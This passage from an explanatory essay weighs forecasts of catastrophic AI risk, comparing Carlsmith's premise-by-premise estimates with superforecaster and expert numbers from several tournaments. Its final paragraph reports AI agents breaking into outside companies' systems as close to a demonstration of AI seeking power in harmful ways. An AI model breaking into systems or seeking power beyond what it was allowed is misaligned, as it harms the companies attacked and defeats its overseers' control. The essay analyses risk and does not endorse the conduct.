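*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which listing many separate ways for something to happen can make it look likely if the estimate for each is slightly too high. Ten independent routes to a trillion dollars of damage, at 5% each, give a 40% chance of at least one. If the correct estimate for each is only 1%, the chance is under 10%. High estimates for the fourth premise may reflect this error, because they often rest on the number of developers and systems that could fail, while low estimates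 for the whole six-step argument may reflect Silver's error.

### How much to defer

Carlsmith said the results had changed his views somewhat, but not much. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers without good arguments, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He also already knew that many thoughtful people saw less risk from AI than he did, so part of the disagreement was not new to him. He was least inclined to defer on the sixth premise because he considers it largely a matter of ethics, a reason that doesn't apply to the fourth.

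He accepted that he had to lower his estimate a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers should make him less worried. Suppose he had put the overall risk at 10% before the exercise, and would have gone up to 14% if the superforecasters had matched or exceeded his estimate. If he thought there was a 20% chance of that, their lower numbers should bring him down to 9%. If he thought the chance was 50%, they should bring him down to 6%.

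His first reason is the least convincing of the three. Much of the dispute is about how much weight each consideration deserves, and he acknowledges that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage there. A review that contains nothing new could therefore still come from a forecaster who weighed the familiar points unusually well.

A separate contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, provides mixed evidence. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on various dangers from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median expert gave 6%. The median chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. That would be a far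 larger disaster than the fourth premise requires, and the forecasts included no dollar threshold.

Carlsmith compared his reaction to that of experts in this tournament who still disagreed with superforecasters after arguing with them. A participant objected that most superforecasters there had not engaged deeply with the arguments, and that at least one group had barely argued at all. Another said that only about a third of a group joined the discussion, and someone else recalled a forecaster who predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Good Judgment's exercise was separate, and its forecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report premise by premise, so these complaints apply much less to the 25% estimate.

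*Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* covers 38 shorter-term questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both clearly beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, but it happened in 2025. This is a reason to raise their estimate for the first premise, and a weaker reason to raise it for the fourth, because faster progress gives people less time to learn from small failures but may also bring better defenses.

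Forecasters with strong records can also give high estimates. Lifland, who gave the fourth premise 90%, reports that he and two colleagues took three of the top four places on the forecasting platform INFER, ahead of every superforecaster who competed there. He had also spent much more time on AI risk than most forecasters. This could have made him better informed, or people who already find the danger plausible may be the ones who choose to study it.

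In April and May 2023, researchers ran a follow-up to the tournament to find out what would change such minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on discussions between eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. A demonstration of AI seeking power in harmful ways was among the possible developments that mattered most to the skeptics. Good Judgment's forecasters gave their final answers that May, three years before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. The break-ins come close to such a demonstration, although they did little harm. A superforecaster could reasonably raise the probability of the third premise because of them and leave the fourth at 25%, which would still increase the implied chance of a trillion dollars of damage.
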